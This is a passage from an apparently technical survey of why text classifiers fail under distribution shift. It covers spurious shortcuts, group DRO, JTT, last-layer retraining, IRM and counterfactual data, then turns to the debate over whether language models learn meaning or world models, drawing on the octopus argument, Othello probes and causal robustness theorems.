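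Lin and colleagues assume that once all the omitted variables are included, the same text would have the same expected loss in the source and the target. This assumption rules out true concept shift. They also assume that every combination of text and context in the target can occur in the source. The bound can therefore show how strong the effect of missing context would have to be to cause the drop, but not that it did.

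The experiments first tested whether the standard estimate is too optimistic, using GPT-4.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on altered versions of those problems. The estimate was too optimistic for both superficial alterations and those that changed a problem's logic. The gap was larger when the logic changed, and explaining it required much stronger omitted variables.

They then trained models to minimise the worst loss that the bound allows. They used Amazon reviews with artificial labels calculated from ten known features, so they could hide some features and know exactly what was missing. Across 100 trials, the advantage of this method over training with the standard estimate grew with the strength of the hidden features.

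Lin and colleagues had to guess the strength for real labels. They split EmoBank, a set of sentences that readers rated from negative to positive, by how positive the writers meant to be. Performance on the target was best with an assumed strength of about 0.8. The best value was only about 0.06 for a hate speech classifier trained on Reddit and tested on Gab, another social network. In both cases, assuming too high a strength made performance worse.

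Lin and colleagues infer that unseen variables matter a lot in EmoBank and little in the hate speech data. This is plausible, since the writer's intention is missing from EmoBank by design, and the Reddit posts came from communities whose users were expected to resemble Gab's. But the best training setting is only an indirect measure of what is missing. The two experiments also used different text representations and tasks, so we can't attribute the gap between 0.8 and 0.06 to the datasets alone.

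### Matching each cause to an intervention

The most direct way to test a suspected cause is to remove it and keep everything else the same. An error that persists is evidence against that cause only if the intervention worked. For example, when Jang and Frassinelli's sarcasm detectors gained little from added context, the models may not have learned to use it. Testing whether the context helps human readers avoids that problem. An error can also have two causes, so it makes sense to try removing both together before ruling either out.

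| Suspected cause | Intervention that should remove the error | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The input is rare | Add many varied, correctly labelled texts of the same kind, without adding a new cue | New texts of this kind are still misclassified as often |
| The model relies on a shortcut | Remove or replace the cue and keep the correct label | The prediction stays the same |
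| Context is missing | Give readers and the model the missing information, and train the model to use it | Readers were already right without it, or are still wrong with it |
| People dispute the label | Decide whose judgment counts, then collect new labels from those people under a clear definition | Annotators and authors already agree, and the model still differs from them |
| The label proportions have changed | Correct the model's probabilities for the new proportions | The model misclassifies a larger share of the texts within each label |
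| The mix of familiar texts has changed | Retrain with weights that match the new mix | Error rates have risen within each narrow kind of text |
| Meanings or definitions have changed | Relabel old texts by current usage and rules, then retrain | People who know the context give the old texts the same labels as before |

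## What repairs reveal about the causes

Researchers have tried many ways to make classifiers rely less on shortcuts, and each attempt also tests a suspected cause. But few of these repairs change only one thing. Many also change how often the classifier chooses each label, which can raise accuracy for reasons unrelated to the shortcut.

### Training for the worst group

Ordinary training (ERM) minimises the average loss, so it gains little by fixing errors in a small group. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

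$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \max_{g} \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \ell(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

Sagawa and colleagues developed an algorithm for this that keeps a weight for each group. Each time it draws an example from a group, it raises that group's weight by a factor that grows with the loss, rescales all the weights to add up to 1, and multiplies the update of the model's parameters by the group's weight. Groups with high losses therefore gain influence as training goes on. The algorithm takes less than 5 percent more time than ordinary training, but every training example needs a group label, so someone must know the shortcut in advance. Ye and colleagues call this a strong assumption.

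On MultiNLI, where negation words are a shortcut to "contradiction", BERT's worst-group accuracy depended on both the training objective and how long training lasted:

| | Trained until it fits the data | Stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 65.7 | 66.0 |
| Group DRO | 66.4 | 77.7 |

Group DRO and early stopping each gained less than 1 point alone, but together they gained 12. A model that has memorised its training examples has almost no loss in any group, so group DRO has nothing left to correct. Early stopping prevents this memorisation, but with ordinary training the model then fits the large groups at the expense of the small ones. The errors therefore came from both the low weight of the exceptions and the model's ability to memorise them, and testing either cause alone would have wrongly ruled it out.

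Giving each group equal weight lowered worst-group accuracy to 64.8 percent, compared with 66.4 percent for the best version of ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that fixed weights overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others, whereas group DRO shifts weight away from a group once its loss falls.

### Using a first model's errors

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) tried to do without group labels on the training data in *Just Train Twice* (JTT). They train a first model for a short time and collect the training examples it gets wrong, the error set $E$. They then train a second model that counts each of these examples $\lambda$ times:

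$$\lambda \sum_{(x,y) \in E} \ell(f_\theta(x), y) + \sum_{(x,y) \notin E} \ell(f_\theta(x), y)$$

JTT relies on a briefly trained model learning the shortcut first, so that its errors include many of the exceptions. The method still needs a small validation set with group labels, which Liu and colleagues use to choose $\lambda$ and the length of the first stage. When they tuned for average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on a dataset of celebrity photographs fell from 81.1 to 40.6 percent.

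Their results for ordinary training also help to separate the shortcut from rarity, which both looked like possible causes of BERT's errors on MultiNLI. Its accuracy in the six groups was:

| Correct label | No negation word | Negation word |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 86.1 | 80.4 |
| Neutral | 81.8 | 67.9 |
| Contradiction | 77.0 | 94.5 |

A negation word lowered BERT's accuracy when the label was entailment or neutral and raised it when the label was contradiction, as we would expect if BERT used negation as a shortcut for predicting contradiction. The rarity of some groups does not explain the results as well on its own, because entailment with negation is the smallest group, yet BERT did much better on it than on neutral pairs with negation.

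JTT finds the exceptions only roughly. On MultiNLI, the first model misclassified 67.1 percent of the worst group's training examples, but these made up only 2.2 percent of its errors, so JTT mostly gave extra weight to examples from other groups. The figures imply that the first model got about 30 percent of the training data wrong.

On CivilComments, the error set contained 96.9 percent of the worst group and, by the same calculation, about 11 percent of the data, which is close to the share of toxic comments. If the worst group is toxic, the first model may have labelled almost everything non-toxic, in which case JTT amounts to giving toxic comments more weight. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the two labels achieves about the same worst-group accuracy on this dataset as group DRO. Gains on CivilComments are therefore poor evidence that a repair has weakened a shortcut. Gains on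 MultiNLI are better evidence because its three labels are about equally common.

### Retraining only the last layer

A classifier can fail on exceptions because it never learned the core feature, or because it learned the feature but gives it too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) distinguished these possibilities in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained a network as usual, then discarded its last layer, which turns the internal features into a score for each label. They replaced it with a logistic regression fitted to a small held-out set with groups of equal size. The internal features do not change, so any improvement must come from how the new layer weights them.

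Their comparison on the two text datasets, all with BERT, was:

| Method | Examples that need group labels | MultiNLI, worst group | MultiNLI, average | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 65.9 | 82.8 | 55.6 | 92.1 |
| JTT | Validation set | 72.6 | 78.6 | 69.3 | 91.1 |
| New last layer | Validation set | 74.7 | 82.1 | 70.1 | 87.2 |
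| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 77.7 | 81.4 | 69.9 | 88.9 |

On MultiNLI, fitting a new last layer achieved about three-quarters of group DRO's gain and lowered average accuracy by less than a point. This takes minutes, while group DRO may require training the whole network several times to find good settings. Training the entire network on a subset of the data with equally large groups reached only 68.9 percent, so the full, unbalanced data seem useful for learning features even though they lead to poor last-layer weights.

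The most direct evidence that networks encode a core feature they barely use comes from images. In one experiment, all the waterbirds in the training photographs were on water and all the landbirds on land. The network's worst-group accuracy was 38.4 percent on birds with mixed backgrounds but 94 percent on the same kinds of birds against plain grey. That network had been pretrained on other photographs, but networks without pretraining gave similar results on stacked pairs of images, where the top image was a shortcut to the label. A logistic regression could recover the core feature even from the internal features of some networks that misclassified every image whose shortcut pointed to the wrong label. Recovery worked poorly for one pairing, the digits above cars and trucks that Shah and colleagues had used to demonstrate simplicity bias, when the digit always matched the label. It worked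 when the digit matched 99 percent of the time.

The evidence for text is less direct. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) fitted new last layers to networks trained in several ways. With the new layers, group DRO and similar methods beat ordinary training by at most 1 or 2 points on any of six datasets, including MultiNLI and CivilComments. Group DRO therefore seems to work mainly by changing the weights on features that ordinary training also learns.

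On MultiNLI, this supports the view that BERT encodes much of what it needs but underuses it. Underuse doesn't explain the whole gap, since 74.7 percent is well below the 81.8 percent that BERT scored on neutral pairs without negation in Liu and colleagues' experiments. On CivilComments, the new layer may have done little more than label more comments toxic, which would also explain why average accuracy fell by 5 points. To check, a tester could keep the old layer and lower its threshold until it flags as many comments as the new one. If worst-group accuracy rises just as much, the result is not evidence about hidden features.

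All three methods need group labels at some stage. *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (Zhou and Zhu, 2025) proposes a method that works without them, by selecting features through counterfactual reasoning and reweighting the loss. Zhou and Zhu report that it gets the best results among methods without group labels and sometimes competes with methods that use them.

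### Writing counterexamples

Developers can also have people write new exceptions to a spurious correlation, instead of giving more weight to existing ones. Kaushik and colleagues had crowd workers edit texts to reverse their labels. Classifiers trained on the originals and edits together relied less on the spurious correlations in the datasets. The editors don't need to know what the shortcut is, but every example takes human time.

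Later results were mixed. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, compared edited data with a similar amount of ordinary data. Models trained on the edited data did not generalise better, and were sometimes less robust on difficult examples. Matching the sizes matters because a repair that adds examples could help simply by providing more data.

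Joshi and He (2021) explain these results in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. The edits teach a model the features that editors changed, but they can keep it from learning other core features. Suppose an editor turns "A superb film, and I saw it twice" into "An awful film, and I saw it twice". Seeing a film twice is a real sign of approval, but it now appears once with each label, so the model learns to ignore it. Joshi and He also found that edits can make existing spurious correlations worse, which could happen if, for example, most editors created contradictions by adding "not".

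If narrow edits are the problem, more varied ones should help. *PairCFR* (2024) trained a T5 model on SNLI with one to four edited versions of each original example. Each version was made in a different way, by changing either the premise or the hypothesis to fit one of the two other labels. Accuracy on other datasets rose with the number of edits. Training with the edits also beat training on three times as many unedited examples, so the improvement can't come only from having more data.

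### Why pretraining helps

Pretrained models such as BERT are less prone to shortcuts than models trained from scratch. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) found that pretrained models did better on natural language inference and paraphrase identification because they generalised from the few training examples that contradicted the shortcut. When such examples were scarce, the pretrained models did as badly as models trained from scratch.

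Training the model on suitable additional tasks at the same time improved accuracy on the difficult examples without lowering it on familiar data. This gain also came mainly from the model generalising better from the exceptions.

Rarity and shortcuts are hard to separate as causes because a model trained on plenty of counterexamples is less likely to rely on a shortcut. Shortcuts therefore reduce accuracy most where counterexamples are rare. The repairs so far all depend on counterexamples. Group DRO and JTT give them more weight, last-layer retraining uses a balanced dataset that includes them, and editors write new ones.

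### Comparing environments

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses a different kind of information. The developer divides the training data into environments, such as sources or periods, and training penalises features whose relation to the label differs between them. If $R^e$ is the average loss in environment $e$ and $\Phi$ gives the model's scores, the usual version minimises

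$$\sum_{e} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \left. \frac{\partial R^e(w \cdot \Phi)}{\partial w} \right|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

The number $w$ multiplies all the scores and is fixed at 1. The penalty measures how much a slightly larger or smaller $w$ would reduce the loss in each environment. It is zero only if the scores already have the best scale in every environment.

Suppose the airline has equal numbers of reviews from two years. The app line matches the label 90 percent of the time in the first year and 70 percent in the second, while the wording matches it 80 percent of the time in both. In the pooled data, each feature matches the label 80 percent of the time, and a classifier that uses either one alone has an average loss of 0.50, so ordinary training does not favor the wording over the app line.

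The penalty is zero for the wording. For the line, the pooled log odds of 1.39 are too low for the first year and too high for the second, so the slopes are −0.139 and +0.139. With $\lambda = 100$, the squared slopes add 3.84 to a total loss of 1.00, which makes the line a much worse choice than the wording.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) can be used without identifying the shortcut, but the shortcut must vary between environments while the core relation stays the same. Early results on text were disappointing. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) reports that Koh and colleagues found no consistent advantage over ordinary training in the WILDS tests. Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) found little benefit on MultiNLI when they used its genres as environments, but better results when they built environments that differed in how common a known bias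 was.

IRM probably failed with genres as environments because the artifacts hardly differ between genres. Gururangan and colleagues' classifier, which was given only the hypothesis, was almost as accurate on new genres as on those in its training data. IRM can't distinguish a shortcut from a core feature if the shortcut works equally well in every environment.

Grunenwald and colleagues therefore constructed their environments. They used three datasets and created a shortcut in each by the three causal routes described earlier (the label producing the cue, a common cause, and selection). In the first case, for example, they inserted "moon" or "sun" before common words such as "the" in book reviews. The shortcut was useful in both training environments but to different degrees, and in the test data they reversed it. Accuracy on the test data, in percent, was:

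| Source of the shortcut | Training | Helpfulness of book reviews | News topic | Film genre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Ordinary | 11.7 | 41.7 | 14.7 |
| | IRM | 67.2 | 79.8 | 72.8 |
| Common cause | Ordinary | 50.1 | 24.4 | 62.2 |
| | IRM | 63.8 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| Selection | Ordinary | 54.4 | 75.6 | 20.9 |
| | IRM | 72.1 | 83.6 | 70.1 |

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) did better than ordinary training on unfamiliar data in all nine settings, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. On familiar data it did worse in all nine, by 2.2 to 11.7 points, because it discarded a cue that was still useful there. The benefit tended to grow with the difference between the environments. When the environments did not differ, IRM had nothing to detect and was equivalent to ordinary training.

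These gains come from favourable conditions. Grunenwald and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by its accuracy on reversed shortcuts. A developer who doesn't know how the data will change can't choose it that way. In their published search for $\lambda$, ordinary training beat every version of IRM in all 12 common-cause settings. This contradicts their statement that IRM always did better, so the common-cause results in the table need an independent check.

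They also trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. The core features that IRM used must have come from pretraining alone, which is further evidence that language models encode more than ordinary training uses. But IRM may fail when developers fine-tune the whole network, because a large model can memorise its training data. The loss and its slope are then close to zero in every environment, so the penalty disappears. Group DRO has the same problem without early stopping.

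### Shortcuts in more realistic data

Grunenwald and colleagues also tested IRM on Bias in Bios, a set of about 400,000 short biographies in which gender and profession are naturally correlated. They chose ten pairs of professions, such as physician and nurse. They resampled the biographies so that the person's gender was the typical one for the profession in 99 percent of one training environment and 80 percent of the other, then reversed the pattern in the test data. Average accuracy was 43 percent with ordinary training and 79 percent with IRM.

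Ordinary training did worst on pairs of professions with similar biographies, averaging 28 percent on the five most similar pairs and 58 percent on the five least similar. This suggests that models rely more on gender when the core feature is harder to use. The researchers also had to mislabel a quarter of the training examples to make gender a competitive predictor, because the descriptions of people's work were otherwise too informative. The correlation between gender and profession is real, but its strength and the environments are still artificial.

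In another test, they put the names of two actors into film reviews, Morgan Freeman mostly in positive ones and Adam Sandler mostly in negative ones. With ordinary training, accuracy was 87.0 percent when the name fitted the review and 57.4 percent when it did not. A strong IRM penalty changed these figures to 72.6 and 67.1 percent, but also lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 75.9 to 71.6 percent. For positive reviews, the penalty overcorrected, and the model did better with the misleading name than without it.

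In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) gave Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, real hospital discharge summaries and asked whether each patient had a given disease. They tested 16 diseases for which gender should make no difference. Changing a single gender word changed the answer in 9.7 to 53.5 percent of cases, depending on the disease.

Their repair needs neither retraining nor knowledge of the shortcut. It reads the model's preference between "Yes" and "No" at each layer. If an early layer and the last one agree and the preference has grown clearly stronger, the method pushes the final answer in that direction. If both favour "Yes" but the preference has hardly grown, it pushes towards "No". Otherwise, it leaves the answer alone.

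This repair fixed 17.7 percent of the errors and made 1.3 percent of the correct answers wrong. Judging by the published rates, overall accuracy rose from about 87 to 88 percent. For high blood pressure, the share of answers that changed with the gender word fell from 53.5 to 38.0 percent, so much of the dependence remained. Telling the model to rely only on clinical findings introduced more errors than it fixed, because it made 2.8 percent of the correct answers wrong and correct answers greatly outnumber errors.

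Some errors suggest that the model underused what it had encoded. In wrong answers where the preference grew steadily, the layers had usually favoured the correct answer, but the model wrote the other one. The researchers could not distinguish these cases from correct answers by the layers' preferences alone, which limits how many errors the method can fix.

### Errors that remain

These methods change how a classifier uses the information in its training data and input. They can't supply information that is missing from both.

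Suppose every post a classifier receives reads "Great, another update", and 60 percent of them are sarcastic. If the classifier always answers "sarcastic", its accuracy is 60 percent overall and zero on the sincere posts. Group DRO with sarcastic and sincere posts as groups would push it towards giving each label a probability of one half. If it then chose labels at random with those probabilities, it would be right half the time in each group, and overall accuracy would fall to 50 percent. Because the posts are identical, accuracy on the worst group rises only as much as accuracy on the other group falls.

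Disputed labels cause a different problem, because all these methods treat the given labels as correct. If annotators mistake friendly remarks in a dialect for abuse, a classifier that correctly labels one harmless is counted as wrong. JTT would then give the mislabeled remark extra weight. IRM would keep the mistake if annotators made it equally often in every environment, because it doesn't penalize consistent mistakes.

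Reweighting cannot help when the training data has no examples of a feature. If "gammon" appears only in recipes, no choice of weights will teach a classifier that it can be an insult. In the waterbird experiment, retraining the last layer worked even though the original training data had no exceptions, but the network already had features for the birds, and the balanced set supplied the exceptions. For a new insult, the model may have neither the feature nor the examples. Pretraining on more recent text could teach it the word, but someone who knows the new meaning still has to label examples to show how to classify it.

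## Whether learned models track only statistical regularities

Some researchers doubt that any amount of text could teach a language model what "gammon" means. On this view, a model learns only which words occur together.

Every trained model fits patterns in its data, so the claim that models track only statistical regularities has to mean that they learn how words relate to each other and to labels but form no representation of the situations the words describe. One version of the claim is that text cannot supply such a representation. Another is that existing models rely on a patchwork of associations, whether or not text could supply a representation.

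### The octopus argument

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, defend the first version. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between a form and something outside language, usually what the speaker intends to communicate. Understanding an expression means recovering that intention. They distinguish the intention from standing meaning, which stays the same in every context. When someone writes "Great, another update" sarcastically, the standing meaning is praise, but the writer intends a complaint.

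"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes a thought experiment in which two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything on land, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict one speaker's replies. Then it cuts the cable and takes that speaker's place.

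The octopus manages small talk well. When the other speaker describes a coconut catapult she has invented, it replies with the kind of praise that similar messages used to get, and she accepts the reply because she supplies the meaning herself. When a bear later chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help. It could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects, however long it had listened.

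Bender and Koller apply the octopus argument only to models trained to predict text. They accept that a dataset in which people have marked sentence pairs as entailment or contradiction contains more than form, and that a good enough model might learn some aspects of meaning from it. A fine-tuned text classifier learns from this kind of label, so the octopus argument does not show that it can learn only word associations. They base their doubts about such classifiers on experimental results, including BERT's failures on HANS.

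### Relations among words

*On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) argues that Bender and Koller's conclusion follows from their definition. If understanding means linking forms to intentions, a system that receives only forms can't understand. But Bender and Koller also predict that the octopus will have no useful answer about the bear, and when they put the question to GPT-2, its reply was useless. The prediction looks weaker now that language models give sensible practical advice about unfamiliar situations. This doesn't refute the argument, because developers also train many current models on images and human feedback.

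In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the definition and argue that a word's meaning lies largely in its conceptual role, which is how the concept relates to other concepts. A postage stamp, for example, is roughly something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. It could be made of glass or exist only online, so a list of objects can't define the word. Texts contain a lot of information about how payment, letters and delivery are related, and a model that learns these relations has part of the meaning even if it could not recognise a stamp. Piantadosi and Hill compare such a model to people who talked about water before anyone knew its chemical composition.

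They treat reference, the link between a word and the things it picks out, as one optional part of a conceptual role. As evidence that text contains the relations, they cite a study in which a model trained only on text recovered much of the structure of colour space, such as which colours are close together. They also concede that language models lack knowledge of the goals and desires behind people's choice of words, which is a serious gap for sarcasm detection.

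Reference may not require direct contact either. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts Mandelkern and Linzen's argument that people can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having perceived it, because they belong to a community that uses the name, and that language models may inherit reference in the same way. The paper also reports that in 2022 about half of NLP researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021) found no definitive reason to think that such models could never understand language, but did not think it obvious that they could.

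Most text classification depends more on conceptual roles (how concepts relate to each other) than on reference (what words pick out in the world). To classify "They lost my suitcase" as a complaint, a classifier needs to relate losing things to travel and annoyance, but it doesn't need to recognise a suitcase. Neither conceptual roles nor reference are enough to classify "Great, another update" if the text leaves out whether the update worked.

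### What a perfect learner could get from assertions

Text might contain indirect evidence of its own meaning. For example, programmers write tests that state what an expression should equal, and people mostly try to say true things. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) ask how much a perfect learner could infer about meaning from such evidence.

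They let the learner query an assertion oracle, which reveals whether two expressions $e$ and $e'$ have the same value in a context $\kappa$:

$$\aleph(e, e' \mid \kappa) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } e \text{ and } e' \text{ have the same value in } \kappa \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

After a finite number of queries, the learner must produce a representation of each expression. A second program, which has no access to the oracle, then uses the representations to decide whether two expressions are equal in any given context. If the second program is always right, the learner has emulated the meaning of the language.

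A learner can give expressions with equal values the same representation in every language where an expression has the same value wherever it is valid, a property that Merrill and colleagues call strong transparency. In arithmetic, for example, "2+6" always equals 8. To represent "2+6", the learner goes through all possible strings, shortest first, until it finds one with the same value, which is "8". It uses that string's position in the list as the representation. It also stops at "8" for "5+3", so the two expressions get the same representation.

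When values depend on context, emulation can be impossible. Suppose a family of programming languages differ only in a hidden number $m$, which may be infinite. A function returns "true" if a number $n$ in the program is less than $m$. The learner queries the oracle about whether the function's output equals "true" for various values of $n$. If $m$ is infinite, the answer is always yes. But if the largest $n$ it tries is 1,000, it would get the same answers with $m = 1{,}001$. The learner therefore produces the same representations for both languages, and the second program must be wrong about one of them when $n$ is 2,000.

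The impossibility result holds only if the learner must be perfect for numbers of any size. If $n$ can't exceed a million, the learner can find the relevant cutoff in about 20 queries by repeatedly halving the range. Merrill and colleagues mention this workaround. They say they have proved nothing about natural languages, but they expect a similar limit there because the value of a word like "it" depends on context. The positive result is no closer to practice, because real texts contain lies, jokes and omissions, which an oracle's answers do not. Neither theorem shows whether a model could learn enough from text to classify reviews well.

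### The Othello experiments

Researchers can also look inside a trained network for a model of the situation. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) describes such a world model as an internal state that changes approximately as the real situation does, and that the network uses to make its predictions. Board games suit this work because researchers always know the real situation.

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A new disc turns over any opposing discs trapped in a line between it and another disc of the same colour, and a move is legal only if it turns over at least one disc. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer on lists of moves to predict the next move. The lists include only the squares where players placed discs, not the rules or the colours, and a disc can change colour many times without its square appearing again.

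*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that the network had 25 million parameters and that its predictions were legal more than 99 percent of the time. To find out whether it tracked the board, researchers used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a fact from a network's internal activations. Early results suggested that the network encoded the board in a complicated way, but later studies showed that a linear probe could read it. *From Tokens to States* (2026) reports that the linear probe's accuracy is over 99 percent.

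A probe shows that information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. The researchers therefore altered the activations to encode a different board, and the predicted moves changed to match. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) points out that this worked even for boards that can't occur in ordinary play. A table of how often each move followed each sequence of moves would have no entry for those boards, so such frequencies can't explain the predictions. Yet the network had learned to represent the board from sequences of moves alone.

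Othello has fixed rules and its list of moves fully determines the board, whereas a review determines much less about the flight it describes. There is some evidence from ordinary language models, such as a finding cited in *From Tokens to States* that Llama-2 represents places and dates linearly. But *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) notes that these models' tasks are too complex to show which statistics in the data produce such representations.

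### Good directions from a bad map

Predicting legal moves in a game is weaker evidence of a world model than it seems. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all are full. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions.

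"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposes two stricter tests. In the compression test, a model should allow the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same situation. In the distinction test, it should recognise the continuations that are possible after only one of two sequences that lead to different situations.

They applied these tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions between points in Manhattan. One model learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and one from random routes. The first model found the true shortest route for 97 percent of new trips. To test how well the models adapted, the researchers also replaced some of their turns with other legal ones, as a roadblock might. The results, in percent, were:

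| Test | Shortest routes | Altered distances | Random routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91 | 92 | 99 |
| Compression | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Distinction (recall) | 20 | 24 | 100 |
| Route is valid, 1% of turns replaced | 69 | 52 | 99 |
| Route is valid, 10% of turns replaced | 8 | 3 | 100 |

The low distinction scores partly reflect the training data. Shortest routes leave out many legal turns, so even a perfect predictor of those routes would give such turns almost no probability, which the test would count as an error. The first model's compression score is harder to explain this way. The shortest route from an intersection to a given destination is usually the same however the driver reached the intersection, so a perfect predictor should treat two routes to that intersection alike when the destination is the same.

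Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from the directions given by the model trained on random routes. The map contained streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others. When they added random errors to correct directions at the same rate as the model's errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so the model had not simply learned the right map and made occasional errors.

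The training data made a similar difference in Othello. A model trained on artificial games did well on both tests and kept playing almost perfectly when the researchers replaced some of its moves. A model trained on championship games did badly on the tests and failed as soon as they replaced moves. The two models had looked alike on the older measures, which were legal moves and probes. Experts avoid many legal moves, so their games contain less information about the rules.

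### From orbits to forces

A network could also represent a situation without using that representation for new tasks. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test for this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by fine-tuning a model on a small new dataset and examining how it generalises. If the model has learned a world model, it should treat inputs alike when they correspond to the same situation.

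They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance and $G$ is a constant. An algorithm searched for formulas that matched the model's predictions. It found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems, including $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law.

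The comparison may be somewhat unfair, because a planet's mass barely affects its own orbit and the transformer may have had no good way to infer it from the positions. But even without the mass, a model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should have predicted that force falls with the square of the distance, and three of the five formulas don't include distance.

Vafa and colleagues gave every Othello board a random label of 0 or 1 and fine-tuned models on a few examples. They checked whether games that had reached the same board got the same prediction. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70, and one with no previous training on the game scored 0.71. The trained models were also more likely to confuse two boards if both allowed the same next moves. When they fine-tuned a model to output the whole board, it often got some squares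 wrong but the set of legal moves right.

These results are compatible with those of the earlier interventions. Changing the board representation can change the predicted moves even if the network doesn't rely on that representation when it learns something new. The gains from retraining only the last layer suggest that fine-tuning can also fail to use information that a network contains. Vafa and colleagues cite an analysis by jylin04 and others that describes an Othello model's internal computations as "bags of heuristics". Many narrow rules, each covering certain positions, could together produce a board state that a probe can decode.

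### What robustness requires

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what any system must have learned if it keeps making good decisions when the distribution changes. They do not examine trained networks.

Predicting how changing a text affects its label requires knowing what causes the label. Suppose half of all messages are spam, and "free" occurs in 80 percent of spam and 20 percent of other mail. A message with "free" then has an 80 percent chance of being spam. Now suppose someone inserts "free" into every message. If senders decide to write spam and choose their words accordingly, the insertion doesn't change which messages are spam, so the chance falls to 50 percent. If readers instead mark messages as spam because they see "free", the chance stays at 80 percent. The training distribution is identical in both cases, so more data from it can't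 show which answer is right.

Richens and Everitt generalise this. Let $U$ be the system's utility, which for a classifier is the negative of its loss. For a shift $\sigma$, let $\pi_\sigma$ be the system's decision rule and $\pi^*_\sigma$ the best possible one. The system must come within $\delta$ of the best result for every shift in a large set:

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\sigma}[U] - \delta$$

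They prove that the system's decisions under all these shifts are then enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the variables that affect $U$. When $\delta$ is small, the errors in the causal model's probabilities are at most proportional to $\delta$, and when the system is perfect, the causal model is exact.

The proof uses the points at which the best decision changes. Suppose that after one intervention, answering "spam" is better than answering "not spam" by an amount $a$, and after another it is worse by $b$. If the first intervention happens with probability $p$ and the second otherwise, the best answer changes when

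$$p\,a = (1 - p)\,b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{b}{a + b}$$

If the system changes its answer at $p = 0.25$, then $a$ must be three times $b$. Enough comparisons of this kind reveal the probabilities and the direction of the causal relations.

The theorem has several conditions:

- The shifts must include interventions on all the variables in the environment, even ones the system doesn't observe, and random mixtures of these interventions.
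- The system gets information about which shift has occurred. A system that does equally well without this information also qualifies.
- The decision must not affect the outcome through the environment. This would rule out a spam filter if spammers changed their messages in response to it.
- The best decision must depend on the distribution, since otherwise a fixed rule would do.
- A few finely tuned environments are exceptions, because some variables in them have no effect on the expected utility.

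Because of the first condition, the theorem doesn't show that any given classifier has learned a causal model. BERT failed on simple changes to sentence structure, so it does not meet that condition. High accuracy on a few new datasets would not be enough either, because a classifier could still fail under other interventions. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts would still require some causal knowledge, but they don't prove it. They also note that interventions are not a natural way to represent some shifts, such as changes in how people select the examples.

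Even for a system that meets every condition, the theorem proves only that someone could work out a causal model from the system's decisions, not that the network contains one.

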